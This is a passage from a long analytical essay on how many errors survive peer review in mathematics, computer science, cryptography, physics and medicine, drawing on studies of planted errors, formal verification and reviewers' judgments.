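These may well be three reports of one person's opinion. An editor of *Mathematical Reviews* sees thousands of reviews and is well placed to have one, but nobody who repeats the remark cites a count. The versions also differ on what is wrong with the papers. "Incomplete" covers every proof with a gap, and an expert could fill many such gaps in a minute, so half seems rather low if that is the meaning.

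Frans and Kosolosky also leave out the joke, reporting only that Davis "states that half of the published proofs contain errors". Bergman's reviews make a figure that high less absurd than it first sounds, but the remark itself is not additional evidence.

### Working back from published errors to referees

Suppose that we did know how many published papers contain a fatal error. Could we work out how many of these errors referees catch? Let *s* be the share of submitted papers with a fatal error and *d* the referees' detection rate. Suppose also that journals reject every paper in which a referee catches such an error and publish all the others. Then a share *sd* of the submissions is rejected, which leaves 1 − *sd* to be published, and *s*(1 − *d*) of the submissions are both flawed and published. The flawed share *p* of published papers is therefore

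*p* = *s*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *sd*).

Solving this for the detection rate gives

*d* = (*s* − *p*) / (*s*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose *p* is 6 percent, the MathArena figure, used here only as an illustration. If 10 percent of submissions are flawed, referees must be catching about 43 percent of the flawed papers. If 20 percent are flawed, they must be catching about 74 percent. In the second case, referees stop 149 of the 200 flawed papers in every 1,000 submissions. The other 51 are published along with the 800 sound papers, so 6 percent of the 851 published papers are flawed.

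The table gives the detection rate for other combinations. Of the papers that Bergman reviewed, 13 percent had wrong results and one third had a serious error of some kind.

| Flawed share of submissions | Detection rate if 6% of published papers are flawed | If 13% are flawed | If one third are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | impossible | impossible |
| 20% | 74% | 40% | impossible |
| 40% | 90% | 78% | 25% |
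| 60% | 96% | 90% | 67% |

We cannot infer what share of errors referees catch from published error rates alone, because those rates also depend on how good the submissions were. A field with very careful authors and useless referees could have the same published error rate as a field with careless authors and excellent referees. In this model, refereeing can only lower the share of flawed papers, which rules out some combinations of detection rate and published error rate, but almost any other combination is possible.

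Real journals also differ from the model because referees usually give authors a chance to repair an error, and many of the repaired papers then appear in the same journal. This has little effect on the estimates. If authors repaired every error that a referee caught and journals published all the papers, the two detection rates for a published error rate of 6 percent would be 40 and 70 percent instead of 43 and 74.

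Resubmission matters much more. An author may send a rejected paper to another journal without fixing it, perhaps because the referee only said that a step was unclear. Suppose that 20 percent of papers are flawed, that each referee has a 74 percent chance of catching the flaw, and that authors try up to three journals. If the referees' chances are independent, about 60 percent of the flawed papers will get past one of them, and the flawed share of published papers will rise from 6 to about 13 percent. Someone who saw only the 13 percent and used the formula would conclude that referees catch 40 percent of errors, not 74 percent.

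### What a journal could count

The calculation would be possible if we also knew the product *sd*, the share of all submissions in which a referee catches a fatal error. A journal could find this number in its own files. Greiffenhagen found that such catches are rare, which could mean either that few submissions contain fatal errors or that referees seldom notice them.

Combining it with an error rate for published papers would decide between the two. If referees catch a fatal error in 2 percent of submissions and 6 percent of published papers still contain one, the model implies that about 8 percent of submissions were flawed and referees caught only a quarter of those. If they catch fatal errors in 5 percent of submissions, the detection rate rises to 47 percent. But the interviewees put no number on "rare", and they may not remember papers that authors quietly withdrew when they could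 not fill a gap. Those withdrawals should count as catches if the gap hid a fatal error.

To estimate the error rate in published papers, specialists would have to check a fair sample of refereed papers much more thoroughly than a referee would. Bergman's reviews come closest, but they cover only one subject and one reader. Having a model flag possible errors could reduce the work. Castillo-Ramirez points out that he needs only minutes to confirm a specific counterexample to a lemma, but might need weeks to certify all the proofs in a paper. Specialists would still have to read some of the unflagged papers in full to estimate how many errors the model missed.

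### Subfields with few specialists

Even a reliable detection rate for mathematics as a whole would not show whether specialists catch more errors than outsiders, because it would average over both groups. Suppose specialists referee 80 percent of flawed papers and catch 80 percent of the errors, while outsiders referee the rest and catch 20 percent. The overall rate is then 68 percent, the same as if both groups caught 68 percent.

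One way to tell these apart would be to compare subfields that have many available specialists with subfields that have very few, but none of these studies does this. Rivin's categories come closest, but he explains the differences between them by the kind of mathematics and each community's standards, and he does not count potential referees. He also suggests that results in category theory are easier for automated systems to analyze, so his low rate there might reflect the software rather than how well specialists check each other's papers.

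Comparing small and crowded subfields by their known errors could easily give the wrong answer. A shortage of specialists makes it harder to find a good referee, which should let more errors through, but it also leaves fewer people to notice an error after publication. Shape of Code compares complicated proofs of uninteresting results to computer programs that nobody has ever run, which also have no known errors. A subfield whose papers only five people can follow may publish hardly any corrections and so look more reliable than a crowded one.

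## How many errors survive in computer science, cryptography and physics?

Proofs also matter in fields where researchers can test a claim by running a program or attacking a system. Such tests have exposed errors in papers that referees approved. Researchers picked most of these papers because they suited a tool or mattered in practice, so the share with errors is weak evidence of the error rate in the field as a whole. Only the AI papers described below were chosen at random.

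### Turning papers into programs

Researchers in programming languages often define a small language, give rules for how its programs execute, and prove theorems about it. In *Run Your Research* (2012), Klein, Clements and colleagues tested nine such papers from the 2009 meeting of ICFP, a conference on functional programming. They wrote each paper's definitions in Redex, their own tool for executing such rules on examples. They then turned the paper's claims into properties that Redex could test, often by generating random programs to look for one that violated the claim.

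All nine papers contained mistakes, which their authors confirmed. In five papers, at least one explicit theorem was false as stated. Klein and colleagues could fix the problems in three of these papers but found no fix for the other two in the modest time they allowed. Those two come closest to having fatal errors, although the team judged that no flaw destroyed the essential contribution of any paper.

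Many of the errors were omissions. One paper had no rule for constants, another had no rule for function types, and in a third, two threads could exchange a message only if another thread existed. The third paper describes a way to speed up programs by storing earlier results, and one of the false theorems was its claim that this never changes what a program can do. Random tests quickly refuted the theorem because it also covered cases where the stored results were wrong from the start. It seems to hold when the store starts empty, which is the case that matters. A specialist who knows what the authors meant could easily assume this condition without noticing that the paper omits it.

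Two of the papers already had computer-checked proofs, and the team did not really expect to find errors in them. In one, the authors had copied their checked code by hand into nearly three pages of figures, and one printed rule named the wrong construct. The other had mistakes in an example about a part of the system that the proofs did not cover.

The paper with the most errors had eight. Its author, Jay McCarthy, was on the team, and another member would have rated himself an expert reviewer for it. Yet that member could not follow the paper's informal explanation until he had studied the formal definitions.

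The nine papers that Klein and colleagues checked cannot confirm the folklore that all mathematical papers contain mistakes, though the team concludes that they do. Even in a random sample, finding mistakes in all nine would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 72 percent, and finding false theorems in five of the nine would be compatible with a rate anywhere from 21 to 86 percent. The sample was not random, because the team chose papers that seemed suitable for Redex.

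Thorough tests can also miss errors. The team returned to a 2007 model that its authors had already tested thoroughly in Redex. Random testing found five more errors in the model and four in the production software it described.

### A protocol that many people used

Chord is a protocol that computers in a network use to find which of them holds a given piece of data. The computers form a ring in which each keeps track of its successors, and they repair the ring as machines join and fail. Its designers introduced it in 2001 and advertised it as provably correct. In *Using Lightweight Modeling to Understand Chord*, Pamela Zave (2012) wrote a short description of the protocol in Alloy, a language whose software searches all cases up to a small size. She found that no published version was correct under the designers' own assumptions about failures. Some disruptions could leave the ring in a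 state that the protocol would never repair, even if no more machines joined or failed.

She later specified a version that she could prove correct, so the basic idea survived. But neglect can't explain why the errors lasted so long, because Chord was among the best-known designs in its field and researchers had studied and built on it for a decade.

### A security proof that stood for fourteen years

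In cryptography, a wrong proof can expose people's messages. OCB2 is an authenticated encryption method, which keeps a message secret and lets the receiver detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof of security, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. According to the proof, anyone who could forge messages could also break the underlying cipher, unless they processed an impractically large amount of data.

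OCB2 cuts a message into blocks and scrambles each with a cipher *E*, which depends on a secret key. Before doing so, it adds a secret offset Δ, which changes with the position of the block and with a number that the sender uses for only one message. It does this in two ways:

XEX(*M*) = Δ ⊕ *E*(Δ ⊕ *M*)

XE(*M*) = *E*(Δ ⊕ *M*)

Here *M* is the input and ⊕ adds two strings of bits without carrying. OCB2 uses XEX for every block except the last, where it uses XE. If someone applies both to the same input with the same offset Δ, the two outputs differ by Δ, which reveals the offset.

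Rogaway knew this, and the first part of his proof shows that the combination of XEX and XE behaves like a random scrambling, provided nobody uses both with the same offset. The second part shows that OCB2 would be secure if its scrambling were random. But an attacker can get the sender to encrypt a two-block message, which applies XEX to the first block. The attacker then sends the receiver a forged one-block message with the same message number. Because its only block is also its last, the receiver applies XE with the offset the sender has already used for XEX. This violates the condition in the first part, so the second part no longer applies to OCB2.

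This is an interface error, as each part of the proof is right on its own. It was fatal because an attacker could use one genuine encryption and a few additions of bits to produce a forgery that the receiver was certain to accept.

Inoue and Minematsu (2018) announced the attack in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, nearly fourteen years after Rogaway's paper. They had been rereading the proof for educational purposes and looking for possible improvements. When they noticed what seemed a tiny flaw, they tried several times to repair it because they believed OCB2 was secure. Within three weeks, two other researchers had extended the attack to recover whole messages. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) combined these results and showed that a small change, using XEX for the last block as well, makes the method provably secure. However, existing software can't read messages encrypted this way, and the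 standards body advised against any further use of OCB2.

Specialists had looked at OCB2. Minematsu co-wrote a 2009 paper that extended the combination of XEX and XE and improved Rogaway's bound for it. In 2013 Aoki and Yasuda published a security analysis that was supposed to cover OCB2, and the attack refutes that analysis too. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) pointed out that Rogaway had been recommending a successor, OCB3, for years, but still called the story "terrifying".

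### Why security proofs get little checking

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) lists ten notable security proofs that turned out to be wrong, all for schemes of practical importance. Seven had appeared at Crypto and Eurocrypt, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. Going by the dates in the paper, the flaws took between two and eleven years to be published, with a median of about seven.

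Koblitz and Menezes mention dozens of other cases, but these don't amount to an error rate. Cryptographers posted 1,251 papers on the field's preprint server in 2018 alone, and we can't tell from the list how many would survive the same scrutiny. The number of known errors also depends heavily on a few people. Koblitz and Menezes single out Mridul Nandi, who with various co-authors found flaws in proofs for eight types of scheme. If Nandi had worked on something else, the published record might look more reliable even though it contained the same flaws.

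Koblitz and Menezes blame working conditions for the lack of checking. Authors and reviewers rush to meet conference deadlines, and the proofs are usually in an appendix that reviewers don't have to read. Journals struggle to find referees willing to write a detailed report, and researchers gain more from writing their own papers than from checking other people's. Koblitz and Menezes base this account on long experience of the field rather than on measurements of reviewers, but it is consistent with how long the errors lasted.

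They also think that the word "proof" discourages outsiders, who assume that only a few specialists could understand or question one. Their example is a security proof that Yehuda Lindell published in 2009 for the procedure by which two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key. In this procedure, each device sends the other the two coordinates of a point on a curve. Lindell's proof covered a version in which the devices check both coordinates, but real devices checked only the first. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker could alter the second coordinate and learn the key about a quarter of the time. A mathematician could have approved every line of the proof without knowing that real devices left the second coordinate unchecked. An engineer who knew the standard would have seen the difference, but probably had no reason to read the proof.

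The field did not welcome their criticism. When the *Journal of Cryptology* printed an earlier paper by the pair, an *Editor's Note* (2007) acknowledged that some cryptographers thought it unsuitable for the journal. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) called their claims "utterly wrong". He argued that intuition about likely attacks is a poor guide, because attackers act after the designer has finished and do things the designer did not expect. In his view, a rigorous argument also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

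This is a good reason to write security proofs, which Koblitz and Menezes agree can be useful. It is an equally good reason to check them, since a wrong proof gives false assurance about attacks that nobody has considered. OCB2 lends some support to both points. Its proof led people to trust an insecure method for fourteen years, but Inoue and Minematsu discovered the attack by rereading that proof.

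### An error in a physics theorem

Physicists have only begun to rewrite published arguments for proof assistants, so there is no error rate for physics, but they have found at least one serious error. It was in a paper on the two-Higgs-doublet model, which adds a second set of Higgs fields to the standard theory of particles. The model makes physical sense only if its potential energy has a lower limit. Maniatis and colleagues published conditions for this in 2006, and other physicists cited their paper widely. When Joseph Tooby-Smith translated the argument into Lean, he found an error that invalidates the main stability theorem (*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, 2026).

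Stability conditions are easy to get wrong. For example, the function *V* = *xy* + *y*⁴ has a lower bound along every straight line from the origin, because *y*⁴ eventually outweighs *xy* unless *y* is zero, in which case *V* is zero too. But if *y* stays at 1 while *x* becomes increasingly negative, *V* falls without limit. Someone who checked only straight lines from the origin would wrongly conclude that the function was stable.

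Experiments were unlikely to reveal the mistake. Nobody has observed a second Higgs doublet, and even if someone had, measuring it would not test whether a theorem about the model follows from its assumptions.

### Mistakes in AI papers

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues drew 2,500 papers at random from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. They asked GPT-5 to list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs and tables that contradict the text. In a second pass, the same model removed apparent false alarms and marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader.

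| Venue | Papers | Mistakes flagged per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake | Trend in mistakes per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% | 4.1 in 2018, 5.2 in 2025 |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% | 3.8 in 2021, 5.9 in 2025 |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% | 5.0 in 2022–23, 5.5 in 2025 |

The overall average was 4.66 mistakes per paper, and the model flagged at least one in 99.2 percent of papers. Just over half of the mistakes were in mathematics or formulas. Most were minor, but not all. In a 2020 paper on controlling a system, the authors relied on a probability density that does not exist, which invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. In another paper, the authors assumed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite, which is false in general and could have been caught by any reader who remembers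 a linear algebra course.

Bianchi and colleagues checked all 316 of the model's flags in a set of 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. They did the checking themselves, knowing what the model had objected to, and used only papers in which it had flagged a substantive mistake, so the figure may be different for ordinary papers. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the model found 60 percent of them.

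If both percentages held for the whole sample, about 3.9 of the 4.66 mistakes flagged per paper would be real, and the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Judgments of severity are even less certain. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the model classified 76 as substantive and the human checkers classified 86, with only 62 in common.

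The upward trend doesn't seem to come from longer appendices, because it also appears in the first ten pages of NeurIPS papers. Bianchi and colleagues point to pressure on authors and reviewers in a field where submissions to ICLR rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. This explanation is plausible, but papers may also have become more complicated. The trend doesn't show that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors than they used to, because submissions may have contained more errors to begin with.

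### Time, readers and independent checks

| Field | Reviewing time | People who know the topic | Check that does not rely on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming languages | Weeks, for conferences | Few for each new language | Running the definitions |
| Distributed systems | Weeks, for conferences | Many for Chord | Searching small cases by computer |
| Cryptography | Weeks, for conferences | Few for most schemes, more for OCB2 | Attacks |
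| AI | Weeks, except at journals | Many in the field, few for each proof | Experiments, which can succeed even if a theorem is false |
| Physics | Usually no fixed deadline | Many for the two-Higgs-doublet model | Experiments, for predictions but not for proofs |

More time would presumably help reviewers, but the evidence that deadlines are the main problem is weak. Journals don't have to decide on every paper by the same date, yet the physics error got through one. Papers in TMLR, also a journal, had 5.5 flagged mistakes on average in 2025, compared with 5.2 at the ICLR conference and 5.9 at NeurIPS. The comparison is crude, because the papers may differ in length and most of these mistakes are small.

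Errors also survived despite many knowledgeable readers, lasting about eleven years in Chord, fourteen in OCB2 and twenty in the Higgs theorem. As in mathematics, people may rely on a well-known result without reading its proof.

An independent check seems to matter more, since Klein and colleagues, Zave and Tooby-Smith all found errors by giving a computer a precise version of the argument. But such a check only helps if someone uses it. Cryptographers could have attacked OCB2 at any time after 2004, but its security proof gave them a reason not to try. Errors are also more likely to be found in fields with these checks, so those fields may look less reliable than pure mathematics even if their referees miss no more errors.

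*Run Your Research* also offers a little evidence on how well reviewers catch errors outside their specialty. The team members worked in programming languages but did not specialize in every paper's subject, and each had to learn the assigned paper before modeling it. They still found errors in all nine papers that the referees had let through. But they were only slightly outside their specialties, and unlike a typical referee, they wrote and tested about 1,200 lines of code for each paper.

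## How many planted errors do reviewers find?

The large experiments with planted errors come from medicine. In the two that give an average, reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the errors.

### Three experiments in medicine

Baxt and colleagues (1998) gave reviewers a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* (Lippert, Callaham and Lo, 2011) reports that 68 percent of Baxt's reviewers did not realize that the results failed to support the conclusions. This resembles an interface error, except that the reviewers had both the results and the conclusions in front of them.

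In the same year, Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two, or about 25 percent. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none. The study mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses found, with group averages between 1.7 and 2.1. But reviewers who knew the authors' names were more likely to recommend rejection, so the names may have affected their verdicts.

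The largest experiment also took place at the *BMJ*. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised three published reports of randomized trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none, and sent everyone the first paper before the training and the other two afterwards. A later analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, found that reviewers reported an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29, 30 and 33 percent. Part of the rise may reflect dropout, because reviewers who left after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued.

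Reviewers most often reported biased randomization. A randomized trial assigns patients to treatments by chance so that the groups are alike at the start. If the assignment is biased, a difference in results may come from the patients rather than the treatment. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this bias, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not reject it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to find most major errors, and say reviewers are especially likely to miss errors concerning the study's context.

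Unfamiliar subject matter can't explain many of these misses. Schroter and colleagues chose trials about medical records and communication, which matter in every area of health care, so that no reviewer would be far outside their expertise. The reviewers still missed about 70 percent of the major errors. If outsiders miss more than specialists do, the additional misses add to an already high rate.

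### What if reviewers stop after the first few flaws?

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was a reviewer in an experiment that seems to have been Godlee's. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws. She listed three and offered to provide more, but the editors never asked for them. She is sure that many other reviewers would have done the same, since nobody needs eight reasons to reject a paper. Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may also have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper.

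This matters because a detection rate counts only the errors that a reviewer reports. If a reviewer notices a share *q* of the errors and writes down a share *w* of those, the detection rate is

*d* = *qw*.

A reviewer who noticed all eight of Godlee's errors and listed three would have a detection rate of 37.5 percent, despite having missed nothing.

Suppose a paper contains nine errors and every reviewer stops after listing three. If reviewers have a 40 percent chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, they will notice 3.6 on average and report about 2.7. If the chance is 80 percent, they will notice 7.2 and report 3.0. The measured detection rate rises only from 30 to 33 percent, although the second group notices twice as many errors. Both figures are very close to the *BMJ* reviewers' results, so we cannot tell from the averages alone whether those reviewers were poor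 or excellent.

Other results from the same trial show that stopping early can't be the whole explanation. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on failures of peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If no reviewer had listed more than three errors, it could not have exceeded about 1.04, so many must have listed four or more. Reviewers who did not reject the papers had no reason to stop early, yet they reported fewer errors than those who rejected them.

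We can use this second group to set an upper limit on the effect of stopping. Roughly two thirds of the reviewers recommended rejecting the first paper. Suppose, very generously, that these reviewers noticed all nine errors, and that the others reported everything they noticed, which was less than the overall average of 2.58 errors. Reviewers would then have noticed at most about 6.9 errors on average, or 76 percent. So the share they noticed lies between 29 and 76 percent.

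It is probably much nearer the bottom of this range. Even a reviewer who lists only the worst flaws should mention biased randomization, but up to 40 percent of those who rejected a paper did not. People also do badly when finding discrepancies is their only task. An NHS summary, *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, mentions a test in which 260 readers missed 95 percent of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Some of these required only arithmetic. For example, each patient in a group of 200 is half a percent, so no result can be 30.3 percent. These readers did not have to reach a verdict on the report, so they had no verdict that would lead them to stop looking early, although they may have become tired.

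Greenhalgh's objection is stronger as a criticism of how journals use reviews. When a reviewer stops at three flaws, an editor who only wants to know whether to publish loses nothing, but an author who fixes those three and submits the paper elsewhere still has five left, and may reasonably believe that a reviewer has checked the rest of the paper.

### Does training help?

One group of *BMJ* reviewers attended a full-day workshop, while another received a package to study at home. The workshop and the package both covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomized trial.

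| Measure | No training | Home package | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors reported in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Major errors reported in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| Reviewers who recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 92% | 84% |

Two to three months after the training, reviewers with the home package found one more major error than the untrained group, a large improvement on 2.13. Schroter and colleagues report that the evidence of a benefit had disappeared six months later. But about two thirds of the difference remained on the third paper, and it lost statistical significance only after adjustment for earlier scores and multiple comparisons. These numbers are compatible with a small lasting benefit or with none. Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly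 improve how well reviewers detect errors.

More intensive help has not clearly worked better. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality*, paired new reviewers with experienced ones for their first three manuscripts and found no improvement in the new reviewers' later reviews.

The increase in recommendations to reject lasted longer than the improvement in finding errors. On the third paper, 91 percent of the home package group recommended rejection, compared with 74 percent of the untrained group. All three papers deserved rejection, so the training may have improved reviewers' judgment, or it may just have made them harsher. We can't tell which, because the researchers sent out no sound paper for comparison and didn't report false alarms. For all three experiments, we know roughly how many real errors reviewers reported, but not how many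 correct statements they objected to.

### Experience and seniority

There is little evidence that editors can find better reviewers by looking for experience. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied 2,856 reviews by 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The journal's editors had rated each review from 1 to 5. Reviewers who worked in university hospitals or had finished their training within the past ten years wrote somewhat better reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal made no clear difference. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, a statistical model using all the characteristics would identify the acceptable one about 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

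Callaham and Tercier also summarize earlier studies. At the *BMJ*, Black and colleagues (1998) found that reviewers under 40 and those with training in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these characteristics explained only 2 percent of the variation in quality. The time reviewers said they had spent did not predict quality. In a study by Stossel, the highest-status reviewers wrote the smallest proportion of good reviews and refused to review most often.

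Reviewers may even get worse with time. Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010) describes a study in which editors rated close to 15,000 reviews over 14 years, and the ratings of 92 percent of reviewers declined. This percentage doesn't show how large the decline was, but the finding fits the impression of the mathematics editor who told Greiffenhagen that junior referees write much more thorough reports.

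All these studies measure how editors rated reviews, not whether the reviewers found the errors. Lippert and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 between the ratings at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and reviewers' ability to detect deliberate errors in a test manuscript. The ratings account for only about 28 percent of the variation in error detection (0.53 squared), so a characteristic could affect detection without affecting the ratings. The journal also stops using reviewers who regularly get low ratings, which leaves less variation among reviewers to explain. Because its editors try to match reviewers to the topic of a paper, the study can't show how much worse a reviewer from another specialty would do.

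Reviewers' instructions may matter more than their seniority. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, a 2019 study of reports of randomized trials, early-career researchers used an online checklist tool. They flagged 84 percent of the items that expert readers considered inadequately reported, whereas the journals' usual peer review flagged only 19 percent. They also wrongly objected to more of the adequately reported items, 37 percent compared with 20 percent in usual review. The usual reviewers therefore objected to adequate and inadequate items about equally often. But the defects were mostly missing information rather than errors, and nobody had asked the usual reviewers to work through the same checklist.

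### Adding a statistician

Medical papers often combine a clinical question with a statistical analysis that many doctors are not well equipped to check. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested whether adding a statistical reviewer helps. Their study is the nearest thing to an experiment on adding a specialist to review one part of an argument that spans fields.

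The Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* sent every paper in the trial to two clinical reviewers. It also randomly assigned each paper a statistical reviewer, a reporting checklist for the clinical reviewers, both, or neither. Two raters who did not know the assignments then scored each manuscript before and after review on 36 items, for a total between 36 and 180. The average score before review was 84.5.

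Papers improved by about 4.6 points during review without a statistician and by 9 to 11 points with one. The estimated benefit of the statistician was 5.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.3 to 6.7. The checklist added only 0.9 points, and its interval included zero. Mailing reviewers a checklist is evidently much less effective than having them answer it item by item.

The statistician doubled the improvement, but 5.5 points is still small compared with the spread in the papers' initial scores, which had a standard deviation of 19 points. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, combined two trials of adding a statistical reviewer and found an improvement of 0.58 standard deviations. Both trials took place at the same Spanish journal and together covered only 105 manuscripts, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

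Papers with a statistician had three reviewers and the others had two, so some of the benefit may have come from having another reader of any kind. Sending some papers to a third clinician could have tested this. The largest gains were in the description of quantitative methods, the clarity of the results and the study design, which suggests that specialty mattered. But papers also improved in organization and style, which a reviewer without statistical training could have helped with.

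These scores measure the quality of the revised manuscript, not how many errors the statistician caught. A review improves a manuscript only if the authors act on it, so a statistician's correct objection could have no effect on the published paper. When Cobo and colleagues later tested the effect of an additional review, authors followed the suggestions in the conventional reviews more closely than those in the additional one.

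### From clinical trials to proofs

We can't infer from the 30 percent detection rate how many errors referees find in mathematics papers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent just under two hours on a paper, whereas a mathematics report takes eight to ten hours. The extra time probably helps, because following a proof takes longer than reading a trial report, even though reported time did not predict the quality of medical reviews.

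The errors are different too. Biased randomization is a familiar fault that a trained reviewer can look for in any trial, whereas a false lemma may be wrong for a reason that occurs in no other paper. But a mathematician has less to take on trust and can test a doubtful step directly. Greenhalgh complains that the *BMJ* treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors rather than one of interpretation and judgment. The complaint is fair for medicine but applies much less to a referee who has to say whether a theorem follows.

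Test papers in medicine also tend to contain many planted errors. A reviewer with an independent 30 percent chance of catching each of nine errors will catch at least one 96 percent of the time. If a proof has a single fatal error, a referee with the same detection rate will miss it 70 percent of the time. Even the 96 percent figure is too high when reviewers differ in ability. With eight errors and a 25 percent chance of catching each, 10 percent of Godlee's reviewers should have found none, but 16 percent did.

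Reviewers stopping early would be less of a problem with only one planted error, because there would be no others to leave out. But planting a realistic error is harder in a proof than in a trial report. If an experimenter changes one step of a correct proof, the later steps may no longer be consistent with it, and a referee can notice the mismatch without understanding why the step is false. An author who makes a mistake without noticing, however, usually writes the rest of the proof to agree with it. Researchers who plant errors to test AI reviewers face the same difficulty.

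Reviewers miss many serious errors even in papers on subjects they understand, and this is the finding most likely to generalize. A test of outsiders therefore needs specialists in the field to review the same proofs under the same conditions. Otherwise, if outsiders missed 70 percent of the planted errors, we might blame their unfamiliarity with the field, even though the *BMJ* reviewers missed about the same share in papers chosen to be familiar to all of them.

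## Do experts judge arguments less well outside their own field?

Experts probably do judge arguments less well outside their own field, but no published experiment seems to have given specialists and outsiders the same flawed proofs and counted the errors each group reported. The best substitutes are studies in which people from different backgrounds judged the same proof, answered the same questions or scored the same proposals.

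Most new experiments with planted errors test AI reviewers instead of people. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), for example, describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) comes closer to varying the distance between a reviewer's field and the paper's, with 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. Two of the AI reviewers had been tuned for machine learning, not astrophysics. They found 1.7 and 2.8 percent of the errors in the machine-learning papers, and neither found more than 2.3 percent in astrophysics. These rates are too low to show whether distance matters, because a reviewer that finds almost nothing in its own field can hardly do worse outside it. An experiment with people would have the same problem if the errors were so subtle that even specialists missed nearly all of them.

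### A calculus proof that divided mathematicians

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They said that its author had submitted it to the *Mathematical Gazette*, an expository journal. The argument is supposed to show that

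∫ *x*⁻¹ d*x* = ln(*x*) + *c*.

The usual rule for integrating a power of *x* fails for *x*⁻¹ because it would require dividing by zero. The author starts with the other powers, *k* ≠ −1, and chooses the constant so that the rule reads

∫ *x*ᵏ d*x* = (*x*ᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (*k* + 1) + *c*′.

The author then lets *k* approach −1. The fraction on the right approaches ln(*x*), and the author concludes that the integral of *x*⁻¹ is ln(*x*) plus a constant.

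This assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which isn't always true. For example, a function that equals *n* between 0 and 1/*n* and zero everywhere else has an integral of 1 for every *n*. But at any given point, its value is zero once *n* is large enough, so the limit is the zero function, whose integral is zero. Swapping the limit and the integral is valid for powers of *x*, but the author doesn't explain why. The conclusion is true, but the argument has a gap that an expert can fill.

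Of the 109 mathematicians, 80 (73 percent) called the argument invalid and 29 accepted it. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17 percent of the pure mathematicians. These percentages imply that only about 30 participants were applied mathematicians, so the true acceptance rate for that group could easily be 15 points higher or lower. But a difference this large between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

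The researchers tested whether the applied mathematicians had overlooked the gap or had seen it and not minded. They told participants that another mathematician had criticized the swap, then asked whether the criticism was reasonable and whether it was enough to make the argument invalid. More than 80 percent thought the criticism was reasonable, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument said it wasn't enough to make the argument invalid. Only five answered as we would expect from someone who had simply missed the problem.

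This suggests that most of the disagreement was about standards, but it isn't conclusive. People tend to defend a verdict they have already given, and someone who had missed the swap might call it unimportant rather than admit to missing it. Asking participants to list every unjustified step before giving a verdict would have been a better test.

The people who rejected the argument did not all have the same reason either, so referees who agree on a verdict may have found different problems. About a quarter of those who rejected it also said that the swap alone didn't make it invalid. In a smaller study that used the same argument, one mathematician said that textbooks usually define the logarithm as this integral, in which case there is nothing to prove, and that the author should have stated which definition the argument relied on. Another thought the argument was probably valid but worried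 about all the calculus hidden in one phrase.

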